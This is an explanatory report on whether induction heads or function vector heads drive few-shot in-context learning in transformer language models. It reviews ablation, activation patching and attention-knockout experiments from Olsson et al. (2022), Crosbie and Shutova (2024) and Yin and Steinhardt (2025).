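# Induction heads and function vector heads: which drives few-shot in-context learning in language models

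## In-context learning, attention heads and how a head's contribution is tested

Few-shot in-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Given the line "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model continues with "Cairo", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. The ability drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and people now use it when they paste a few samples of what they want into a chatbot.

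Much of the research on how models learn in context concerns attention heads, components that carry information from one place in a text to another. A model can have more than a thousand of them, and researchers have credited two kinds with in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came next. A function vector head, or FV head, passes on a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "name the capital". This report is about which of the two few-shot learning depends on.

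In the models tested so far, few-shot in-context learning depends mainly on function vector (FV) heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled FV heads and induction heads in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's commercial systems. Few-shot accuracy fell much further when they disabled FV heads than when they disabled induction heads. Induction heads matter for copying and for how well a model predicts the later part of a long text. Nearly all the evidence comes from disabling heads and measuring what gets worse, so the conclusions depend a good deal on how researchers disable the heads and what they measure.

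### Tokens, layers and heads

The models discussed here are transformers, which predict the next token in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The transformer first represents each token in the prompt as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately.

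Each of these components reads the vector at a position, computes a new vector from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After any layer, the total at a given position is

total after the layer = total before it + perceptron's output + sum of the heads' outputs.

After the last layer adds its outputs, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

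Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run in parallel and that each adds a separate term to the sum. An experimenter can therefore test a single head by removing its term, or swapping it for another, and letting the rest of the computation carry on. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and Pythia 6.9B, an open model that several of these experiments use, has 1,024.

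Only the heads move information between positions. At the colon after "Egypt", the perceptron has nothing to work with except what the residual stream at that colon already holds, whereas a head can fetch something from "Athens". Its output at position *i* is

output at *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ,

where *j* runs over the current position and all earlier ones, and xⱼ is what the head reads from the residual stream at position *j*. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and settle where the head looks. The matrix W settles what it writes, that is, how the information it picks up there changes the total at position *i*.

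Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it writes, and the dispute about induction heads and FV heads depends on this distinction. Two heads may both attend to "Beijing" from the last colon, but one might write a vector that makes "Beijing" more likely as the next word, while the other writes a vector that makes later layers produce capitals. Their attention patterns on this prompt would look the same.

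### Tasks that copy and tasks that do not

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, divide few-shot tasks into extractive and abstractive tasks. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt and the model has to pick it out. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the correct answer is "pen", the first item in the list. Finding a person's name in a sentence is also extractive. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as the capital of Egypt (another example from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*), the French for an English word, or the past tense of a verb.

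The distinction between extractive and abstractive tasks is less clear than the definitions suggest. Todd and colleagues classify labelling a film review "positive" or "negative" as abstractive, since the label is not part of the review. But a prompt with ten labelled reviews will usually contain both labels, so a model can get some answers right by repeating one of them. Şahin and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing every example whose answer matched the answer to the query. On three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, the accuracy of a conventionally trained model with a billion parameters fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. Across all 34 of their abstractive tasks, it fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. The larger drop probably overstates the role of copying, because removing the right label from a two-label task leaves only examples with the wrong one, which would mislead a person too. Still,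 a good score on an abstractive task does not by itself show that a model did something other than copy.

### Two measures under one name

Researchers have used "in-context learning" for two quantities, and this accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about which heads matter.

Few-shot accuracy, the more familiar measure, is how often a model answers correctly when the prompt contains several example pairs followed by a query. Yin and Steinhardt used ten pairs per prompt, 100 prompts per task and 19 tasks.

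The other quantity needs no tasks at all, only ordinary text. Later tokens are easier to predict than early ones, because more has gone before, and the size of the improvement indicates how well the model exploits what came earlier. The unit is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 5% means a loss of about 3.0, and a probability of 10% a loss of about 2.3. Then

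token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500,

averaged over many texts. A larger value means more improvement.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, introduced the score in this form, but with the sign reversed. They acknowledged that the choice of tokens 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary. Token 500 is near the end of their 512-token texts, and by token 50 basic facts such as the text's language and document type are usually clear. They reached the same conclusions with other positions. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, instead average over tokens 40 to 60 and 490 to 510 so that an oddity at one position does not distort the result.

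Olsson and colleagues describe both conceptions of in-context learning and choose falling loss because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks, although it does not isolate any particular behaviour. They also assumed that this measure correlates, on average, with task performance, which is not necessarily true.

Suppose a model is good at grammar and at repeating text, and has no other skill. Long news reports repeat many names and phrases, so the model's average loss on them falls from 3.2 at token 50 to 2.5 at token 500, a substantial token-loss difference of 0.7. The capitals prompt ends with a colon, and the earlier colons were followed by "Athens" and "Beijing", so the model raises the probability of those two cities and answers with one of them. On 100 such prompts it gets perhaps 3 right. A second hypothetical model, poor at repeating but good at spotting what the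 examples have in common, might name 85 capitals correctly while its loss on news reports falls only from 3.0 to 2.9. The two measures of "in-context learning" would therefore rank these models in opposite orders.

Copying is often possible in ordinary text. In the 41.7 billion tokens on which Şahin and colleagues trained their models, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had occurred earlier in the same stretch of text, a repetition that an induction head can exploit. When they computed the token-loss difference only at positions that copying could not predict, the sudden jump that the measure usually shows early in training disappeared, so the standard version mostly tracks copying.

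Because this score is a difference, a model can do well on it by predicting poorly at token 50. Kapl and colleagues report that a looped model, which runs the same block of layers more than once, improved more between early and late tokens than a standard model did, but its predictions were still worse at the end of the text.

### Disabling a head

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model loses. The simplest method, zero ablation, replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside the model. Suppose a number in the head's output normally varies between 4 and 6. The later layers were trained with values around 5, so setting it to zero gives them an unfamiliar input instead of just removing information. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suggested this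 as a likely reason.

They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts (5, in the example above). This removes whatever varies between prompts and keeps the rest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, because a head's routine contribution, to grammar for example, can stay in place while the prompt-specific information is removed. Zero ablation is still used, for example in the main experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

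Mean ablation requires choosing which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that a name occurs twice in a sentence. Every sentence in their task repeated a name, so an average over those sentences would have preserved that information. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead. The same problem arises with FV heads. On prompts that all ask for capitals, a head that signals "name the capital" will write much the same vector each time, so replacing its output with the average over those prompts would remove almost none of the signal. Averaging across many different tasks weakens the signal. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average across their task dataset, and also tried zeros and the output of another randomly chosen head. Their findings held under all three methods.

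Ablating enough heads of any kind makes a model worse at everything. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, or up to about 205 heads in a model with 1,024. To tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from losing those particular heads, experimenters usually also ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads and count only the damage beyond what that causes.

A random draw from the whole model can still be a misleading control, because some layers may matter more than others whatever their heads do. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) therefore draws its random heads from the same layers as the ablated induction heads, with the same number from each layer. Yin and Steinhardt's main control draws from the whole model, but they also ran separate ablations of random heads in particular layers.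 Controlling for layer is worthwhile here because FV heads tend to sit slightly deeper in a model than induction heads.

### What an ablation can show

If accuracy falls well below the random control, the model was using those heads on those prompts, but the ablation doesn't show how. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads involved are induction heads. At the second "John", these heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as expected. But instead of making the model repeat "went", their output signals that "John" has occurred twice, which steers other heads away from copying "John" and towards "Mary". An ablation could show that these induction heads contribute to the answer, but a reader who knew only that and their name would probably guess wrong about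 how.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation supports the claim that the intervention changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the experimenter has found the mechanism, or the only mechanism. The effect may also differ on other prompts.

A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which do little while certain other heads are working but take over when an experimenter removes those heads. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that such backups make up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an important head can look fairly unimportant. They also warn that accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first. If ten heads each add a little to the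 score for "Cairo", removing any one of them may leave "Cairo" in first place and the accuracy unchanged. Both points matter more for the negative half of the short answer, that few-shot accuracy hardly needs induction heads, than for the positive half. Backup heads can hide a model's dependence on the removed heads, but they are a poor explanation for a large drop in accuracy.

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more targeted. The experimenter replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on a different prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter saves an output while the model processes "The Louvre is in", inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore a behaviour,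 whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The score that identifies FV heads comes from this restorative kind of patching.

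## The 2022 study that credited induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021, two years before anyone described FV heads, in two-layer transformers without multilayer perceptrons. These models are small enough that a researcher can work out much of their computation from the weights. In 2022 a larger team at the same company, Anthropic, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Many later papers start from that proposal, often stating it more strongly than the team did.

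### The induction circuit

An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. Together they form an induction circuit. On the sequence A B C A, where each letter can stand for any token, the circuit works as follows.

1. The previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and adds a record of the token there. The position of B now holds the information "B, preceded by A", and the position of C holds "C, preceded by B".
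2. At the second A, the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at B matches, so most of the head's attention goes to B.
3. The induction head reads which token stands at that position and writes a vector that raises the logit of B, which makes B a more likely continuation.

An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form one. A head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position it could attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. Each vector depends only on the residual stream at its own position, and nothing at B's position shows that A came before it until a previous-token head adds that information.

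The circuit does not depend on what A and B are. Unlike a memorised pair such as "San" and "Francisco", it also works for a surname that never appeared in the training data or a string of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2 that produces the same result. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

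Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the two-head account in two-layer models, and Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment published with the 2022 paper. When they replaced the previous-token head's attention with the fixed rule "attend to the token before", they recovered 99% of the head's effect on the loss. A similar rule for the induction head, based on exact matches, recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained even in these small models.

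### The induction score

Tracing circuits through the weights is much harder in large models, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt draw 50 random tokens, repeat the sequence once and calculate

induction score = (1/50) · Σᵢ A(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for *i* from 1 to 50,

where r′ᵢ is a token in the second copy, rᵢ₊₁ is the token that came after it in the first copy, and A is the head's attention from r′ᵢ to rᵢ₊₁. They average the result over 1,000 sequences. Because the tokens are random, ordinary knowledge of which words go together is no help.

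Suppose a four-token sequence appears twice: "plum seven grey door plum seven grey door". From the second "plum", a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first "seven". From the second "seven", it gives 0.8 to the first "grey", and from the second "grey", it gives 0.8 to the first "door". From the second "door", it gives 0.3 to the second "plum", which is the token after the first "door". The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.16 here and about 0.014 if the repeated sequence had 50 tokens.

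Olsson and colleagues used a close variant of the induction score, with four copies of a 25-token sequence, and called it the prefix-matching score. Their definition of an induction head also requires copying, meaning that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attended as an induction head would but mainly raised the logits of other tokens. The induction score does not measure copying, so these heads score high even though they don't meet the definition.

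In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova identify induction heads by attention alone, because earlier work had found high copying scores in many heads that have little to do with induction. They acknowledge that their method identifies these heads by behaviour and does not verify the mechanism. The same limitation applies to most studies of large models.

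### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and many of these had no MLP layers. Six were full-scale models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the team measured the token-loss difference and scored the attention heads.

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped early in training. It was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. In the small models, the jump came somewhat earlier, at 1 to 3 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The team called the jump a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. In a large model, it comes 1–2% of the way through training and is big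 enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve.

Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never showed the jump. The team also compared predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name the passage repeats. It became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Both changes would be expected from a model that has just learned to repeat sequences.

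The coincidence holds for models of all sizes, but it is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, that this may be when a model first learns to make heads in one layer use the output of heads in an earlier one. Induction heads need that ability, but so might other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. The timing is also coarse for the full-scale models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. Each checkpoint came after about twice as much training as the one before, so roughly one would fall inside the window.

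### Causal evidence in small models

To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In these "smeared key" models, the key at each position is a mixture of two keys:

new key at *j* = *s* · (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) · (key at *j* − 1),

where training sets the value of *s*, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If *s* is 0.3, the key at B in our sequence is 30% B and 70% A. A head at the second A can then find B without help from a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the jump, one-layer models should now show it, and they did. Two-layer models made the jump earlier than usual.

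Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that point, whereas this experiment tests whether forming the circuit causes the ability to appear. But the change gives every head access to the preceding token, which could help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

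The strongest evidence comes from ablation. The team set the output of one head at a time to zero at successive checkpoints, performing more than 50,000 ablations in all. In the small models without perceptrons, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The team considered the result only suggestive for small models with perceptrons. A perceptron might combine the outputs of two heads, or work well enough with either one, and in those cases removing one head doesn't reliably show how important it is.

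Two caveats apply to these results. First, the team kept all attention patterns as they were in the intact model during each ablation. A previous-token head matters mainly because it determines where an induction head attends, so ablating it this way leaves its main contribution in place and can make it look unimportant. Second, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. The team attributed this to the damaged model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for in-context learning to improve.

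Removing heads one at a time can also miss redundancy. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model on a small classification task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to supply its label. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the remaining heads could perform the task without it. Yet with every other head in its layer switched off, that head still reached 98% accuracy. If redundancy distorted the 2022 ablations, it probably made induction heads look less important than they were.

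### Extending the claim to large models

Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models because the computing needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model. By their estimate of the growth rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 10,000 times as much computing as the 13-million-parameter one. For large models, they relied mainly on the timing of the phase change and on three less direct arguments.

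The researchers looked for induction heads that do more than copy. In the largest model, they found one that seems to help with translation. Given a sentence in English, then in French, then in German, it attends from each word to the word in an earlier version that matches the meaning of the next word. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its output did not always directly raise the logit of the correct word, and the researchers guessed that later layers process it further.

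Another head in the same model handled an abstract pattern. The team wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. If it had attended only to the numbers, at random, the figure would have been about 25%. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category.

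These heads also repeat random sequences, so they meet the strict definition of an induction head. The team proposed that the heads apply a looser version of the same rule, finding something *similar* to the current token and predicting something similar to what followed it. The examples make this plausible, but the team picked them by hand and did not test whether disabling either head made translation or classification worse. Crosbie and Shutova make the same criticism of the classification example.

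The weights of a two-layer attention-only model also show that induction heads should improve predictions as a text goes on, and the team found no other mechanism in that model that would explain the improvement. This is good evidence that induction heads contribute something in larger models too, but it doesn't show how much.

Finally, the team extrapolated from small models to large ones. Their measurements looked much the same in both, and the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same. In their view, the main alternative was that large models, which have many more heads, develop other combinations of heads during the phase change, and that above some size these combinations matter more than induction heads.

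The team graded how well each kind of evidence supports the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, no perceptrons | Small, with perceptrons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form during the jump | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
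| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads that translate or match patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| Analysis of the mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similar measurements at all sizes | None | None | Analogy |

For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *something*, the team rated the causal evidence as strong in both kinds of small model.

### How later papers described the result

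In the abstract, Olsson and colleagues call their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and write that induction heads "might constitute" the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They say the evidence is causal for small attention-only models and correlational for larger models with multilayer perceptrons.

Later papers that cited the study dropped much of this caution. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) lists it among studies that "demonstrated the causal relationships" between induction heads and in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) states that ablating the heads "wipes out most in-context learning" and does not mention model size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports, also without qualification, that the 2022 team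 attributed the ability to induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) calls the heads "the primary mechanism underlying ICL [in-context learning] in Transformers".

Some later papers kept the hedge. Singh and colleagues write that the induction circuit "may be responsible" for many in-context abilities, and Crosbie and Shutova call the 2022 results initial evidence. The original paper did give some encouragement to stronger readings by describing its six arguments together as "relatively strong, though not conclusive".

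The change in the meaning of "in-context learning" mattered more. Yin and Steinhardt say the prevailing view is that induction heads are the key mechanism for *few-shot* learning, and they cite the 2022 paper as one of its sources. They also say the study covered only attention-only models with one to three layers, which understates its range, but they are right that it did not measure few-shot accuracy.

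### Why the study could not settle the few-shot question

The token-loss difference leaves out whatever a model has learned from the context by token 50. In a few-shot prompt with ten countries and their capitals, each pair takes about four tokens, including the colon and comma, if each name is one token. The whole prompt then ends at around token 42. A model could work out the task perfectly from a passage of that length without increasing its token-loss difference.

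The results suggested that the measure was missing something. After the phase change, Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same token-loss difference in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, although work on GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that few-shot accuracy improves greatly with size. The larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The team found the constant score strange and suggested that the same improvement is harder to achieve from a better starting point. They also warned that the mechanism behind the score could change later in training while the score stayed the same. Their case is therefore stronger for the phase change than for a finished model.

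The ablations could not fill this gap because they used the same measure and covered only models with up to six layers. The team also had no alternative kind of head to test, since no one had yet identified FV heads.

The study and its successors do support the claim that induction heads can perform few-shot tasks whose answer is already in the prompt. The head that matched months and animals attended to earlier copies of the correct label. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model was in effect guessing between the two labels in the prompt, with accuracy of about 50%, until induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%. An induction head could solve both tasks by finding the right example and copying its label, but this would not work for an abstractive task such as naming capitals. To find out how much few-shot learning depends on induction heads, researchers had to remove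 them from larger models and measure accuracy on the tasks themselves, as Crosbie and Shutova did in 2024.

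## Removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) had already run a similar test on a much larger model, OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They measured its accuracy on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one and five examples in the prompt.

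Removing each head separately on every task would have taken too much computing, so the team estimated how important each one was:

importance = average of |head's output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output|.

The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output were set to zero. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all heads. The team then zeroed the least important heads, 10% at a time, and average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

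To test whether the important heads were induction heads, Bansal and colleagues added up the induction scores of all heads and tracked how much of the total remained as they removed heads. Much of it remained after they removed 20% of the heads, and it fell steeply only after 40%. Unimportant heads therefore tended to have low induction scores. Heads that mattered for prompts with examples also tended to score higher than heads that mattered for prompts without any.

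The overlap is weak evidence, because the 30% of heads that the model needed still number nearly 1,400 and could include many heads of other kinds, such as FV heads. The team never removed only the induction heads.

### Removing the top 1% and 3%

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from two newer models, Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They chose InternLM2-20B partly because it is very good at retrieving a single fact from a long text, which they compare to what an induction head does, so it may depend on induction heads more than a typical model does.

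They ranked the heads by induction score, measured on four copies of a sequence of 50 random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scores reached 0.98. They then ablated the top 1% and the top 3% of heads (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 in InternLM2-20B). For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

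Mean ablation replaced each targeted head's output with its average over 500 long samples of ordinary English. These samples contain no few-shot examples, so the averages carry no information about the task. The ablation therefore removes whatever information the head took from the examples, whether a label to copy or a summary of the task.

### Letter patterns and word pairs

The first group of tasks used meaningless labels, so the model had to infer from the examples what they stood for. In the repetition task, "V S V S" has the label "Foo" because two letters alternate, and a random sequence such as "M B K O" has the label "Bar". Two similar tasks used sequences like "V H H H" and "C B V B C".

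In the word-pair tasks, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that shared a word with the query, so "mango monkey" could not appear as an example for "mango shark". A harder version adds furniture with animals and fruit with professions, making four labels. The model then needs both words to choose the label, whereas either word is enough in the two-label version.

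The model's answer was the permitted label it gave the highest probability, so guessing would score about 50% with two labels and 25% with four. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 10 examples for the two-label tasks and 20 for the four-label task.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
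| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

On the repetition task, ablating about ten induction heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from nine correct answers in ten to six in ten, and ablating about 31 reduced it to chance. Ablating random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. On the easy word-pair task, the smaller ablation had little effect when the prompt contained ten examples. With five examples, ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 11 points, compared with one point for random heads.

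The results do not depend on mean ablation. When Crosbie and Shutova set the outputs of the top 1% of heads to zero, Llama-3-8B scored 59.5% on repetition, almost the same as with mean ablation. Zeroing 3% of heads, drawn at random from nearly the whole model, had practically no effect (91.2%), whereas mean-ablating layer-matched random heads had lowered the score by nearly 12 points. The ablation methods differ, but the contrast suggests that the matched layers matter more than most and that matching by layer was the fairer control.

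### Standard language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard datasets with two labels each. A model can often do such tasks without any examples, so they calculated

benefit from examples = accuracy with ten examples − accuracy with none.

The clearest result came from SUBJ, where the model decides whether a sentence expresses an opinion. Llama-3-8B scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. With the top 1% of induction heads ablated, it scored 52.7% without examples and 60.7% with ten, which reduced the benefit by 63.8% to 8.0 points. Ablating random heads reduced it by 11.8%. In InternLM2-20B, ablating induction heads reduced the benefit on SUBJ from 20.3 to 11.9 points, and ablating random heads did not reduce it.

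SUBJ is a weak test of whether the heads matter only for using examples and not for understanding sentences. Accuracy without examples stayed the same, but Llama-3-8B was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, is a better test. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered RTE accuracy by 3.9 points without examples and by 6.8 points with ten, while ablating random heads lowered it by 2.1 points in both cases. The induction heads mattered more when there were examples to use, but the difference is modest.

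Some of the large percentage drops reflect small changes in accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, Llama-3-8B's benefit from the examples fell by 113%, but the examples had raised its accuracy by only 2.2 points, and its ten-example accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.5%. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, by contrast, ablating random heads reduced the benefit from 10.2 to 7.7 points, while ablating induction heads raised it slightly, to 10.6.

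Replacing the labels with "Foo" and "Bar" made ablating induction heads much more damaging. On SST-2, ablating the top 1% lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 93.0%. A model can use the ordinary meaning of "Positive" to label a review without relying on the examples, but it can get the meaning of "Foo" only from them. The effect was less consistent in InternLM2-20B, whose accuracy with the meaningless labels fell from 80.1% to 61.7% on RTE but only from 94.1% to 93.4% on SST-2.

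### Blocking only the induction pattern

An ablation removes everything a head does. To find out whether the induction pattern itself was responsible, Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but stops it from attending to chosen positions. A head's attention to position *j* is

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ measures how well the key at *j* matches the current query. Setting sⱼ to minus infinity makes the attention there zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to one. Suppose a head at the final colon gives 0.7 of its attention to the labels, 0.2 to the first token of the prompt and 0.1 to the query. With the labels blocked, it gives 0.67 to the first token and 0.33 to the query.

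The researchers stopped each token from attending to whatever had directly followed earlier tokens of the same category. A colon could no longer attend to the labels that came after earlier colons, and a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that came after earlier fruits. In sample prompts, they had seen the top-scoring head in Llama-3-8B show both attention patterns. From the last colon, it attended mainly to labels, especially the correct one, which fits the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. Such patterns were not consistent across all the heads and prompts they looked at.

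The next table compares knockout with full ablation for the top 3% of heads, again in per cent correct with ten examples.

| Model and task | Intact | Heads ablated | Pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 |

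In Llama-3-8B, blocking the induction attention pattern caused more than half the performance loss that ablating the heads did, and in InternLM2-20B it caused a greater loss than ablation. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this pattern to function. The InternLM2-20B result may also have a simpler explanation. Ablation replaces a head's output with a fairly harmless average, but a blocked head still outputs information from the wrong tokens.

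The knockout also helps explain why ablation hurts performance on the letter tasks. Induction heads are well suited to detecting the repetition in "J E J E", so ablating them might have stopped the model from seeing the pattern, whatever it had learned from the examples. But in these tasks the knockout applied only to labels, newlines and colons, so a head could still match letters within a sequence. Blocking the top 1% of heads in this way still lowered Llama-3-8B's score on repetition by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 for ablating them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from disrupting how the heads used the examples.

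### Whether the damage came from induction

These experiments are good evidence that a few heads with high induction scores matter for few-shot accuracy in both models. It is less clear that these heads matter because they perform induction. Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether any of the heads they ablated were also FV heads, although the method for finding FV heads had appeared the year before.

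Yin and Steinhardt later found, in other models, that heads with high induction scores tend to have fairly high FV scores too. They suggest that earlier ablation studies credited induction heads with effects that came from some of those heads also behaving like FV heads. To guard against this in their own experiments, when they ablate one type of head, they keep any that rank high on the other type's score. They cite both studies described here as showing that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but only Crosbie and Shutova removed them.

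Attention knockout cannot rule this explanation out. Todd and colleagues had found that FV heads also attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, which are the labels in these tasks, so blocking attention to the labels would disrupt both kinds of head. The two kinds differ in what they write after reading a label, but the knockout changes only which positions a head can attend to. Crosbie and Shutova also did not report a control in which they blocked the same positions for random heads, so some of the damage might come from blocking the labels for any head that reads them.

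Later work on Llama-3-8B points to another role for such heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) ablated 3% of the heads and checked whether the model still answered with one of the labels in the prompt, using seven datasets that included SUBJ and SST-2. Ablating what they call induction heads hurt accuracy mainly because the model often stopped using those labels. On this account, the heads do more to restrict the model's answers to the available labels than to help it choose the correct one.

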